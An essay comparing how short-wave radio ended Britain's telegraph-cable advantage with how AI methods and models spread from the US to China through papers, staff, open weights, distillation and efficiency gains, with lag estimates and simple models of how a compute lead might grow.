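The Royal Navy could protect Britain's telegraph cables from German submarines, but it could not stop radio from offering a cheaper way to send messages. Marconi sent his first radio signal across the Atlantic in 1901, but radio did the cables little harm for the next 25 years. Then, in 1926 and 1927, short-wave radio services opened from Britain to Canada, Australia, South Africa and India. They threatened the cable companies so badly that the governments of the British Empire backed a merger to save the cables.

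### Why long-wave radio left the cables in place

Engineers at first believed that only very long waves, thousands of metres from crest to crest, could travel far. Transmitting them required enormous antennas and a great deal of power. *Linking Continents with Twenty* (Humphrey, 1927) describes a station at Rocky Point, on Long Island, whose antennas were each about three miles long and hung from twelve steel towers 440 feet high. The station used 200 to 400 kilowatts. A station in Argentina used 800 kilowatts, but only a small fraction of this left the antenna as radio waves, according to the magazine *Radio Broadcast* (1925).

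Such a station still cost less to build than a cable. In 1919 the Marconi Company, the British firm of the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi, offered $3,048,000 for 24 long-wave transmitters, or $127,000 each. Towers and antennas were extra, but an ocean cable had cost roughly £2 million, or nearly $10 million, even before the war. But a Post Office official told an inquiry in 1912 that wireless, though cheaper than a cable to set up, probably had higher running costs for maintenance and wages, according to *Via Wireless* (1912).

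Long-wave stations also carried few words, because atmospheric static forced operators to send slowly. Humphrey gives an average of 20 words a minute for 18 hours a day, or 21,600 words a day. The messages were not private either, as Germany had found during the war. Before the war, the Marconi Company claimed to charge 30% less than the cables wherever the two competed, but the cables kept most of their business. In Radio Broadcast (1926), Marconi recalled that his hope of finding something cheaper than the cable had "seemed to a great extent frustrated".

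### The American navy and RCA

Long-wave radio appealed more to a government that wanted to stop depending on British cables. The best long-wave transmitter in 1919 was an American machine, General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, which spun at high speed to generate a steady radio wave. The Marconi Company wanted exclusive use of it.

Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, describes how the navy stopped the sale. Hooper, a naval radio officer, warned his superiors, and Franklin Roosevelt, then acting navy secretary, asked General Electric to talk to the navy before signing. In April Rear Admiral Bullard told the company's directors that the sale would give Britain a monopoly on world communications. He also told Owen Young, a vice president, that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. Howeth found no record of Bullard's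 instructions, so it is unclear how closely Wilson was involved. General Electric gave up the sale, although it had spent over $1 million on the alternator and had no other ready buyer.

The navy then suggested that General Electric set up a radio network. Officers helped draft a charter in which the navy promised to ask Congress for an American monopoly. The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, hesitated to sign it, and the company went ahead without him. It bought the British holding in Marconi's American subsidiary. The owners sold partly because they feared that Congress would ban foreign control of American stations.

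As a result, General Electric incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919. RCA took over the subsidiary's stations, patents and staff. Its rules allowed only American citizens as directors and limited foreigners to a fifth of the voting shares. Bullard attended board meetings for the government.

RCA did not make the United States fully independent, because the new company still needed foreign stations to receive its messages. It had to sign a traffic agreement with British Marconi to send messages to Britain, and British, Danish and Japanese objections kept it from building a station in China for years.

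Nominally American cables were also partly foreign-owned, even the Pacific cable that President McKinley had wanted wholly under American control. According to evidence given to the Senate in 1921 and cited in a U.S. Naval Institute review of the late 1920s, an American company owned only about a quarter of the firm that ran the Pacific cable, two British companies held about half, and a Danish company held the rest.

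The United States had also hoped to gain from Germany's defeat. During the peace conference, the American postmaster general complained to Wilson about British control of communications and urged a new system with the United States at its centre. But Britain and France kept the German Atlantic cables they had seized, and Japan kept control of the cable island of Yap. The United States disputed this until 1922, when a treaty with Japan gave it equal cable rights on the island.

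### Short waves and the beam

By then Marconi was working on short-wave radio, which would make the alternator obsolete. Short waves, of 100 metres or less, can be used over long distances because electrically charged layers high in the atmosphere send them back to earth. Most experts at the time thought they would travel in a straight line into space.

In April 1923 Marconi sailed south from Cornwall on his yacht, listening to a transmitter on the coast broadcasting at a wavelength of 97 metres. Baker's *A History of the Marconi Company* (1971) reports that the signals weakened for several hundred miles and then grew stronger. At the Cape Verde Islands, 2,230 nautical miles away, a one-kilowatt signal was louder at night than one from a powerful long-wave station.

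Daylight weakened the signals. In August 1924 the press reported that Admiralty experts had found the system useless by day, according to *Wireless Telegraphy*. Two months later Marconi's engineers tried a 32-metre wave at only 12 kilowatts, and Sydney could receive the signals for 23.5 hours out of 24.

Short waves also allowed smaller antennas, so engineers could hang a second row of wires behind the first to reflect the signal. This concentrated the power in a narrow beam aimed at one station. The British transmitter for Canada, at Bodmin in Cornwall, had five masts 277 feet high. The Spectator (1926) compared Bodmin's 27 horsepower with the 1,850 in the antenna of the Post Office's new long-wave station at Rugby.

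| | Long-wave radio | Short-wave beam | Ocean cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of transmitter | 200 to 800 kilowatts | about 20 kilowatts | not comparable |
| Usual speed, words a minute | 20 | 100 | 35 to 100 |
| Highest speed, words a minute | 100 | 250 | about 500 on the newest cables |

At its usual speed, a beam station could send 108,000 words in an 18-hour day, five times as many as a long-wave station. The newest cables, which had a metal alloy around the conductor to reduce the smearing of signals, were faster still. But most of the world's cables were old and would have been very expensive to replace, while short-wave radio needed an investment that the U.S. Naval Institute's review called "ridiculously low".

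### What the cable companies lost

The operator of the Australian beam service had guaranteed 20,000 words a day in each direction, and the service could handle more than three times that. By December 1927 the four Empire services together were carrying traffic at a rate of nearly 35 million words a year.

Some of this was new business, but much of it came from the cables. Baker says that by 1927 the cable companies had lost nearly half their traffic on the routes where they competed with the beam. But The Spectator (1928) reported in July of that year that the Eastern group still carried much more traffic than its wireless competitors on such routes. Baker's history is sympathetic to Marconi, and The Spectator was commenting on a speech by the head of the Eastern company. The true loss was probably somewhat below Baker's figure, since a loss of nearly half would have left the two sides with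 about equal traffic.

Lower prices hurt the cable companies as much as lost traffic did. A report by the Empire's governments, the Imperial Wireless and Cables Conference (1928), explains that the companies had cut their rates to compete with the beam and so earned less on the messages they kept. On the route to Canada, where cable and beam charged the same, there was no crisis. On the routes to Australia, South Africa and India, the beam was so profitable that its operators could have cut rates much further, so the cable companies could not win a price war.

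The Pacific cable, which several of these governments owned, was in the worst position. They had finished laying a second cable along part of the route at the end of 1926, and the beam service to Australia opened the following April. Ashburton Guardian's *Wireless and Cables* (1928) mentions reports of heavy losses. The cable's managers had also contributed to these by cutting their rates in February 1927, before the beam opened.

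Customers benefited from the competition. The Press (1928) reported that a press union told the conference that a message from London to Australia had taken four or five hours before the beam opened, but afterwards often took twenty minutes by the same cable. The union wanted cheap telegrams, so it had good reason to praise competition. Still, if the cable could deliver in twenty minutes, its operators had evidently had little reason to hurry before.

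### Protecting the cables from a British invention

Britain faced the same dilemma as an established business when a new product would destroy the value of what it already owns. A British company had developed beam radio and the British Post Office ran the stations in Britain, but the cable businesses it was ruining were mostly British too. If Britain held radio back, foreign companies could use it to take the traffic anyway.

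The conference met in January 1928. Its members feared that the Eastern group would close down while it was still rich, share out its reserves and sell its cables to the highest bidder, who might be foreign. They ruled out both subsidies and leaving the matter to the market. Guaranteeing the cable companies a minimum income would probably have cost public money before long, and sharing revenue between cable and radio would have left them under separate managements. The conference therefore recommended putting cable and radio under one company.

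The Eastern group and the Marconi Company had already begun their own merger talks. They agreed to give the cable side 56.25% of the votes, although in their announcement, as the U.S. Naval Institute summarised it, they described cables as a business of the past and radio as the future. The new group would buy the governments' cables and lease the Post Office's beam stations for 25 years.

The terms give an idea of what each technology was worth. The group would pay a basic rent of £250,000 a year for the beam stations, which had barely opened. For the Pacific cables, it would pay £517,000 once and take over their remaining debt. The cash price of the cables was therefore equal to just over two years' rent for the beam stations.

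In return for this monopoly, the governments wanted some control. The group had to stay British, and governments could take over its network in wartime. It needed an advisory committee's consent to raise its rates. It could keep all its net revenue from communications up to £1,865,000 a year, but half of anything above that had to go to lower rates or other purposes the committee approved. The conference also asked governments not to permit rival services within the Empire, because these would take away much of the scheme's value. The merged companies started in April 1929, and the one that ran the network later became Cable and Wireless.

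Baker thinks Marconi's directors threw away a winning position, because the cable companies would have been almost out of business within a year or two. He blames a board on which only Marconi understood the technology. *Grabbed Beam Radio* reports a better reason, which the chairman, Lord Inverforth, gave shareholders. The government had kept the Empire services for the Post Office, so the company could expect only a royalty from them. The cable companies were likely to start a rate war over its foreign services, and they had large reserves for one, while Marconi's company had only recently recovered from heavy losses.

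The merger did preserve cables that the Empire still needed. Radio signals faded, sometimes for long periods, and many colonies had no radio service. Each system could also back up the other. In November 1929 an upheaval on the Atlantic seabed broke ten of the 21 cables, and operators moved the traffic to beam radio without serious disruption. But customers had to pay for the cables as well as radio. At a press conference in Cape Town in 1935, the leader of the Australian delegation attacked the group's £52 million of capital and asked for cheaper rates, according to *Cables and Radio*.

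The merger could not protect the cables from radio stations outside the Empire. Baker reports that at least two of Marconi's main competitors bought his beam equipment and had their engineers design an equivalent that did not infringe his patents. By the end of 1929, the main short-wave stations in the United States, France and Germany had similar antennas, as the company's own Marconi Review (1929) acknowledged. American investors had responded within days of the British merger announcement. The International Telephone and Telegraph Company and the Mackay cable companies announced a combination in New York with a reported capital of $300 million, compared with $265 million for the British group.

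### When the lead ended, and why

Radio caused the crisis of 1928, more than a year before the Depression. The private cable companies had seen their earnings fall only slightly by then, but they were worried about the future. During the Depression, total business shrank while radio took a growing share of it. The Depression and radio together brought the cable companies close to bankruptcy in the 1930s. Without radio, the companies could have expected their profits to recover with world trade.

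Britain at first remained the largest owner of cables as profits fell. British owners had about two thirds of the world's cable by length in 1892, and British companies still had about 58% soon after the First World War, when American companies had about 32%. A cable that earned little could stay in service for decades, and no American company was going to lay thousands of miles of new cable in a business that radio was making unprofitable.

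American-financed companies had competed with Britain on the North Atlantic since the 1880s, but they took the worldwide lead only after 1945, when Britain could no longer afford to renew its network. Porcellacchia and colleagues find that British firms could not pay for new systems as fast as they retired old ones, while the United States kept expanding its network. They don't measure how much of this was due to Britain's war debts, but Britain had spent so much on two world wars that it had less to invest than the United States did.

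The length of the British lead therefore depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly of North Atlantic cables | 1866 | 1880s | about 20 years |
| Secure profits on the Empire routes | early 1870s | 1927 | about 55 years |
| Most of the world's telegraph messages | by 1900 | after 1927 | at least 27 years |
| Largest share of the world's cable | 1860s | about 1945 | about 80 years |

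The third line is the least certain, because Porcellacchia and colleagues have published a figure only for 1900.

In 1899, Germany and France began trying in earnest to end the British lead. Britain's profits held up for 28 years after that, and its lead in ownership lasted about 46 years, so both pass the ten-year test of durability. Over that period, the rivals' cables did less to weaken the British companies than a radio system that a British company had developed.

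### Why cables still mattered

Radio let other countries bypass British cables, but it was less private. The conference said that radio could not yet fully replace cables because it lacked "complete secrecy and certainty". Directing the signal in a beam reduced the area where others could pick it up, and sending at high speed meant that they needed special equipment, but neither would stop a government determined to listen.

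Cables kept messages secret only from people without access to the line, as Germany had learned from the Zimmermann telegram. A country without its own cables could use someone else's, which let the owner read its messages, or use radio, which anyone could try to intercept. Radio therefore weakened Britain's ability to cut other countries off much more than its ability to read their messages. Owning a cable gave the best protection, so governments still valued cables after investors had lost interest in them.

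A typical cable carried 40 telephone calls at once in the 1950s and 40,000 in the 1990s. In the 1980s American companies were quick to adopt fibre-optic cables, which send data as pulses of light. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that the share of the world's data flows crossing an American-owned cable has risen from under 20% in the early 1990s to about 70%. That is slightly above Britain's 65% share of telegraph messages in 1900.

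Control of the world's cable traffic thus became concentrated again, this time under the United States, but not immediately after Britain lost its lead. The United States became the leading owner of cables after 1945, and its large share of the traffic came some forty years later with a new technology. The 70% share includes cables that American companies own jointly with others, and a part-owner may find it harder than a sole owner to shut out a rival. By the same measure, Chinese-owned cables carry 20% to 30% of the world's data, some of which also crosses American cables.

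Radio has lost most of the long-distance traffic it once took. Porcellacchia and colleagues found satellites on only 0.3% of the routes that data took across the internet, mostly on the first or last leg. Countries that want to avoid American or Chinese cables are again planning their own, and several of the largest systems due by 2035 will bypass waters that a rival controls.

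## How models and methods spread without the leader's infrastructure

Short-wave radio let other countries send messages without using a British cable. Nobody can run AI without compute, but a country with few chips can still get the leader's methods, and sometimes its models. That country's engineers can read published research, hire people who have worked for the leader, and train their own models on the outputs of better ones. They can download some models free and try to steal others. They also keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer chips. The United States has roughly seven times China's compute, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind.

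### Papers and people

Published research spreads fastest, because every laboratory can read a paper on the day it appears. But a paper usually leaves out the data and the failed experiments, and the leading American companies now publish less. According to Stanford HAI, 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 were released without their training code. In 2020, about half had open training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size of some of their largest models and how long they trained them.

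Chinese laboratories are more open than American ones. In testimony published by Brookings, Kyle Chan describes how they release detailed technical reports along with their models. American engineers can read how DeepSeek saves compute, while Chinese engineers often have to guess how OpenAI uses it, so published research may now help the leader as much as its followers.

People know things that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and how to keep a huge training run from crashing. An engineer can take that knowledge to a competitor within weeks, but it goes out of date quickly, and some of it is useless to an employer with far fewer chips.

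The compute lead also attracts people. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that many Chinese researchers work in American laboratories, partly for the pay and partly for the greater access to compute. That attraction may be weakening. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. China is probably keeping more of the people it trains, though this doesn't mean that those already in the United States are leaving.

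### Stealing a model

A model's trained parameters, or weights, contain most of what an expensive training run produced. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff. It concluded that developers could not yet protect their models against the most capable states.

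One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy a terabyte, which gives the company time to notice.

A state with the chips to run a stolen model can use it immediately, but the model doesn't show the thief how to build the next one. It also loses its value quickly. A spy who stole the best public American model in December 2026 would have been only about three months ahead, on general tests, of someone who downloaded the best free one. An unreleased model would be much more valuable. Thieves and their victims both have reasons to keep quiet, so it is hard to tell how much theft has contributed to China's progress.

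### Models that anyone can download

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. A foreign government can run the model on its own machines and retrain it for its own purposes. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's customer service system, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

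The largest open-weight models need many data-centre chips to run, but smaller ones soon match their performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year.

This supply depends on companies giving away an expensive product. Chinese companies do it partly to win users abroad, while most of the best American models are available only as a paid service. If Chinese companies needed more income, or Beijing decided their models were too valuable to share, other countries could keep the old models but would get no new ones.

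Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies another limit. Companies with closed models may be able to improve them continuously by training on user feedback. This is harder for developers of open-weight models, because many of their users run the models on their own computers or through other companies.

### Learning from a better model's answers

Distillation can begin on the day a better model goes on sale. A developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The answers are better training material than most text on the internet because the developer can ask for worked solutions to the problems its own model handles poorly.

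Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported large distillation campaigns. The operators spread their questions over many accounts to hide who they were. Anthropic attributes some of the campaigns to DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories. American companies now share information to stop such campaigns.

Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress. It can improve a model only up to a point, and American researchers recognise that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations. A follower also needs a good model to start with, cannot distil a model that the leader keeps to itself, and would find it hard to overtake the leader by imitation alone. Stopping distillation would therefore probably widen the gap, but Chinese laboratories could still make progress.

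### Getting more from each chip

Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so they work hard on efficiency. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into parts and uses only a few for each word. American developers use it too. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only about 55 billion at a time, which saves roughly 95% of the arithmetic.

Other methods save memory. An ordinary model compares each word with every earlier one, which becomes very demanding in long documents, so DeepSeek designed its models to skip most of these comparisons. Developers can also store each parameter less precisely. A trillion parameters take two terabytes at 16 bits each but only half a terabyte at four, though too little precision makes a model worse. These savings are especially useful in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

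In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly such improvements add up. Using results from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14:

compute needed after t months = compute needed today × 2^(−t/8)

At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would need about 22 months to match today's best model using the same share of its compute (8 × log₂ 7 ≈ 22). A leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make the wait about 14 months. Chinese laboratories trail by less than that. Distillation probably helps, and efficiency may be improving faster than it did before 2023. A laboratory that is short of chips can also use a larger share of them to train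 its best model.

### How far behind the followers are

Analysts usually measure a follower's lag as the time between its model and the first leading model that scored as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Epoch AI uses its own. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, uses 17 separate tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), cover only cybersecurity. Wang gives a single figure for Chinese laboratories in general.

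| Source | What it compares with the best closed or American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | The best open-weight model, on general ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight models since January, on general ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
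| AISI, July 2026 | Two leading open-weight models, on cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | The best open-weight model, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Wang, November 2026 | Chinese laboratories | 6 to 9 months |

The estimates differ partly because of when people measure. Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that scored about as well as one Anthropic had released on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December, although neither model had changed. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, which would make the lag only 52 days. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that just one model scored higher on another Artificial Analysis index on 23 October. Because a lag grows by a day every day until the next release, an average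 is more informative than a figure for any one date.

The size of the gap also depends on the skill being tested. The previous version, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind in general ability when it came out. But it scored only 32.2% in tests of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the opposite pattern in China's GLM-5.2, which was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025 but as good at cybersecurity as one from February 2026.

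Open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on secret ones. That probably explains much of the difference, and suggests that the shortest estimates of the lag make open-weight models look better than they are.

Wang's estimate of six to nine months is harder to reconcile with Raschka's. Since the best open-weight model is Chinese, Raschka's index puts China's public models no more than about three months behind. Wang doesn't explain his estimate, but he may be allowing for unreleased American models or for abilities the index doesn't cover. A lag of four to seven months fits most of the evidence.

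The lag has not changed much over time. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten through most of 2025. Export controls and huge American spending have not widened the lag, but followers have not caught up either.

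The same lag in months can mean a larger difference in ability if AI is improving faster. Epoch AI compares the average four-month gap it reports to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### What the tests miss

Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, so the true gap isn't necessarily larger. Outsiders are therefore comparing released products, while a government would want to know what each laboratory can do in private.

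Tests also become too easy. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares models on the tests that mattered in each period. On one set, the open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched the best closed model of its period, with 94.1 against 95.5. As with MATH, the gap may have narrowed partly because scores were nearing the tests' maximum. Interconnects argues that open models are always catching up because closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks.

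Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. The trial was small and covered only one organisation, but it suggests that a company choosing a model for real work might see a larger gap than Raschka's index shows.

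### Having the model and being able to use it

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI compute, argues that using AI on a large scale may matter more than having the best model. He compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make a product as good as its competitor's, but it can't make nearly as many units if the competitor has ten lines.

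Heim explains that even American AI companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models, so China can set aside enough for a few important projects. But it lacks the compute to run many copies of its models, try many ideas at once and support a large number of companies. Heim compares AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times the compute, roughly his estimate of the American lead in 2025, could employ ten times as many.

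Heim expected China to match American models in 2025, which it had not quite done by December 2026. But his main argument doesn't depend on that forecast, and DeepSeek's limits on its non-paying users suggest that the shortage is real. The "employees" comparison exaggerates the benefit to the American economy, since American data centres also serve customers in other countries.

Some of those data centres run Chinese models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, reports that at least 16 companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also helps customers run Chinese models on its chips. American infrastructure is therefore helping Chinese models to spread.

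Washington's November rule does little about this practice because it restricts the supply of compute to Chinese companies, whereas these hosts run downloaded Chinese models for others. Bresnick argues that the practice brings China influence and income, and undermines the American aim of leading in both chips and models.

It also leaves the United States with considerable power over the users. A Brazilian company that uses DeepSeek through Amazon depends on Amazon's servers, even though the model isn't American. China can't take back a model that Amazon has already downloaded, but Washington could order Amazon to close the company's account.

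### Is there a substitute for compute?

AI so far has no equivalent of radio, which could replace telegraph cables because it carried the same messages without them. Efficient methods reduce the number of chips a task needs, but every task still needs some.

Greater efficiency also helps whoever has more compute, as Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). When training becomes cheaper, more people can afford a model of a given quality (the "access effect"), but everyone can also build a better model with the compute they already have (the "performance effect"). If a leader has 70 units of compute, a follower has ten, and a new method doubles what each unit can do, the follower can now do what used to take 20 units and the leader can do what used to take 140. The follower is better off but still has a seventh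 of the leader's capacity.

This depends on the leader learning the new method too, which it usually can because Chinese laboratories publish so many of theirs. It also depends on extra capacity staying valuable. For some jobs, such as translating routine letters or sorting customer complaints, a model only has to be good enough. Once the follower can do such a job for everyone who needs it, the leader gains little from having the capacity to do it seven times over. Heim's argument is strongest for work where better AI always helps, such as scientific research or finding flaws in an enemy's software.

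Cheap models could still hurt the leader by forcing down prices, as radio did to the cable companies. Willison notes that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. American companies need income and confident investors to keep buying chips, and free or cheap Chinese models could reduce both their income and investors' confidence. But radio also left the cable companies with expensive equipment that had lost much of its value, and more efficient models need not do the same to chips. They do more with the same chips, so American companies could use the freed capacity for other work, provided that customers wanted more AI.

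### Which country can make better use of AI

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, changes the balance of power when a country spreads it through its whole economy, which takes decades. He thinks inventing a technology or dominating a new industry matters less than people assume. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States grew faster by using new machine tools in many industries. Japan seemed to be winning in electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy. Ding attributes such differences largely to education, and especially to how many ordinary engineers a country trains.

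If Ding is right, it matters little who made a model, and when Airbnb uses Qwen, the American economy gets most of the benefit. He has also argued that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them, so his theory has tended to favour the United States.

Recent evidence is more mixed. China's "AI Plus" programme is meant to bring AI into factories, hospitals and public services. Wang thinks China is coordinating the spread of AI through its economy better than America is, and cites a survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than twice the American share. Chinese manufacturers are also well placed to put AI into robots. Unitree, for example, says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

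The United States still seems better placed in office work and software, where adoption mostly requires compute and good models. China may do better in manufacturing. But spreading AI through an economy takes a lot of compute, so a chip shortage that hardly affects China's best models could limit how widely they are used.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that military innovations spread quickly when they are cheap and fit existing habits, but stay with a few countries when they are expensive and require extensive reorganisation. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies went further in changing how they fought.

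Open-weight models make many military uses of AI cheap, so on Horowitz's theory those uses should spread quickly to any force that can reorganise around them. The United States has an advantage in uses that need huge amounts of compute, such as running thousands of cyber operations at once. It's less clear whether the United States or China will find it easier to reorganise. The American armed forces have far more recent combat experience, but they also have established services and career paths to protect, and the Pentagon has quarrelled with one of its most capable AI suppliers. China's leaders can order changes from the top, but they may be reluctant to let junior officers experiment.

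## Whether AI could make a lead grow instead of shrink

AI now does much of the work of building better AI, whereas telegraph cables did nothing to help engineers design better cables. This difference is the strongest reason to think that cable history could be a poor guide to AI. Britain's rivals had time to copy its factories and ships because the technology changed slowly. A country trying to copy an AI leader might fall further behind while it did so.

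The argument for lasting dominance has four steps:

1. The country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments.
2. More research produces better AI sooner.
3. Better AI does better research, so the lead grows.
4. The leader turns its better AI into economic or military dominance before anyone can catch up.

All four have to hold, and the evidence gets weaker from the top of the list to the bottom.

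Analysts used to value compute mainly for training larger models, but chips can also run automated researchers, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats compute as a workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading company's chips could do the work of at least several million top researchers if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands. A country with nine times as many chips as a rival could run nine times as many automated researchers, however many people its universities train.

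### How much AI research AI already does

AI's share of the work has risen quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few per cent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision is a more telling measure, because writing code is only part of research. That share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, and two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the company.

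METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

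Outsiders can't check this result properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That is a reason for caution, but Anthropic removed the evidence to avoid helping other AI developers, which also shows a leading company trying to keep its methods from spreading.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in the original version and has kept growing exponentially. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers. Research also requires judgment about what is worth doing, and METR's public tests show that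 AI is still weak at this. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

There is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, at least at one company. But a follower also uses AI for research, so the lead grows only if the leader gains more from automation than the follower gains from automation and copying combined.

### An illustration of how far a lead could grow

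A simple model shows how these forces combine. Measure the gap in months of the leader's progress. Each month the leader advances by one month, and the follower's own research advances by s months. The follower also absorbs a fraction d of the remaining gap, by reading papers, hiring people, distilling models or stealing them:

change in the gap each month = 1 − s − d × gap

The gap stops changing when these effects balance:

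settled gap = (1 − s) / d

Suppose the follower has a ninth of the leader's compute, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The follower then does research a third as fast as the leader (s = 1/3). The gap settles at 6.7 months if the follower absorbs 10% of it each month (d = 0.1), and at 33 months if it absorbs only 2%.

The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured d, but the square root has some support. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. Nine times as many researchers don't make progress nine times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and some tasks have to wait for others.

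The right comparison may be between two laboratories or two national projects instead of two countries, which changes s:

| Leader's compute compared with follower's | Follower's research speed (s) | Settled gap if d = 0.1 | Settled gap if d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 0.33 | 6.7 months | 33 months |
| 3.5 times | 0.53 | 4.7 months | 23 months |
| 2 times | 0.71 | 2.9 months | 15 months |

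Most of the evidence fits a current lag of four to seven months, which is close to the upper figures in the d = 0.1 column. A lag of that size is compatible with a large compute lead and a lot of copying, but it doesn't show that the gap would stay small if copying became harder.

Even then, the gap would take time to grow. A leader that started five months ahead and cut the follower's absorption from 10% to 2% would be about 11 months ahead after one year and 25 months after five. The gap would grow without limit only if the follower could absorb nothing. In that case, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute would fall eight months further behind every year.

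Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation. In this model, stricter controls lower s and better security lowers d. If a leading American laboratory kept 3.5 times its competitor's compute, absorption would have to fall from 10% a month to 2–4% to produce such a lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects tighter security to reduce leaks but not stop them by 2027 and 2028, the years it considers crucial. A company that isolated its researchers on a military base without phones would lose many of them. In the group's scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. It pools 10% of the world's compute in one national project, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%, so much of America's lead in compute lies outside its leading project.

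### A fuller model, with and without copying

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model to study whether two rivals could agree to pause AI development. Its formula for the settled gap has the same form as the one above, but in this model compute keeps growing and better AI speeds up research. The capability scale runs from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field.

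Gan assumes, based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Gan then uses a model to explain how both could be true. A follower that had kept pace through its own research would need six months or less to close a six-month gap, so one that needs 12 must have been getting most of its progress from the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, and the last stretch depends on the follower's own slow research. In Gan's baseline, the follower absorbs 10.6% of the gap each month, and 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader.

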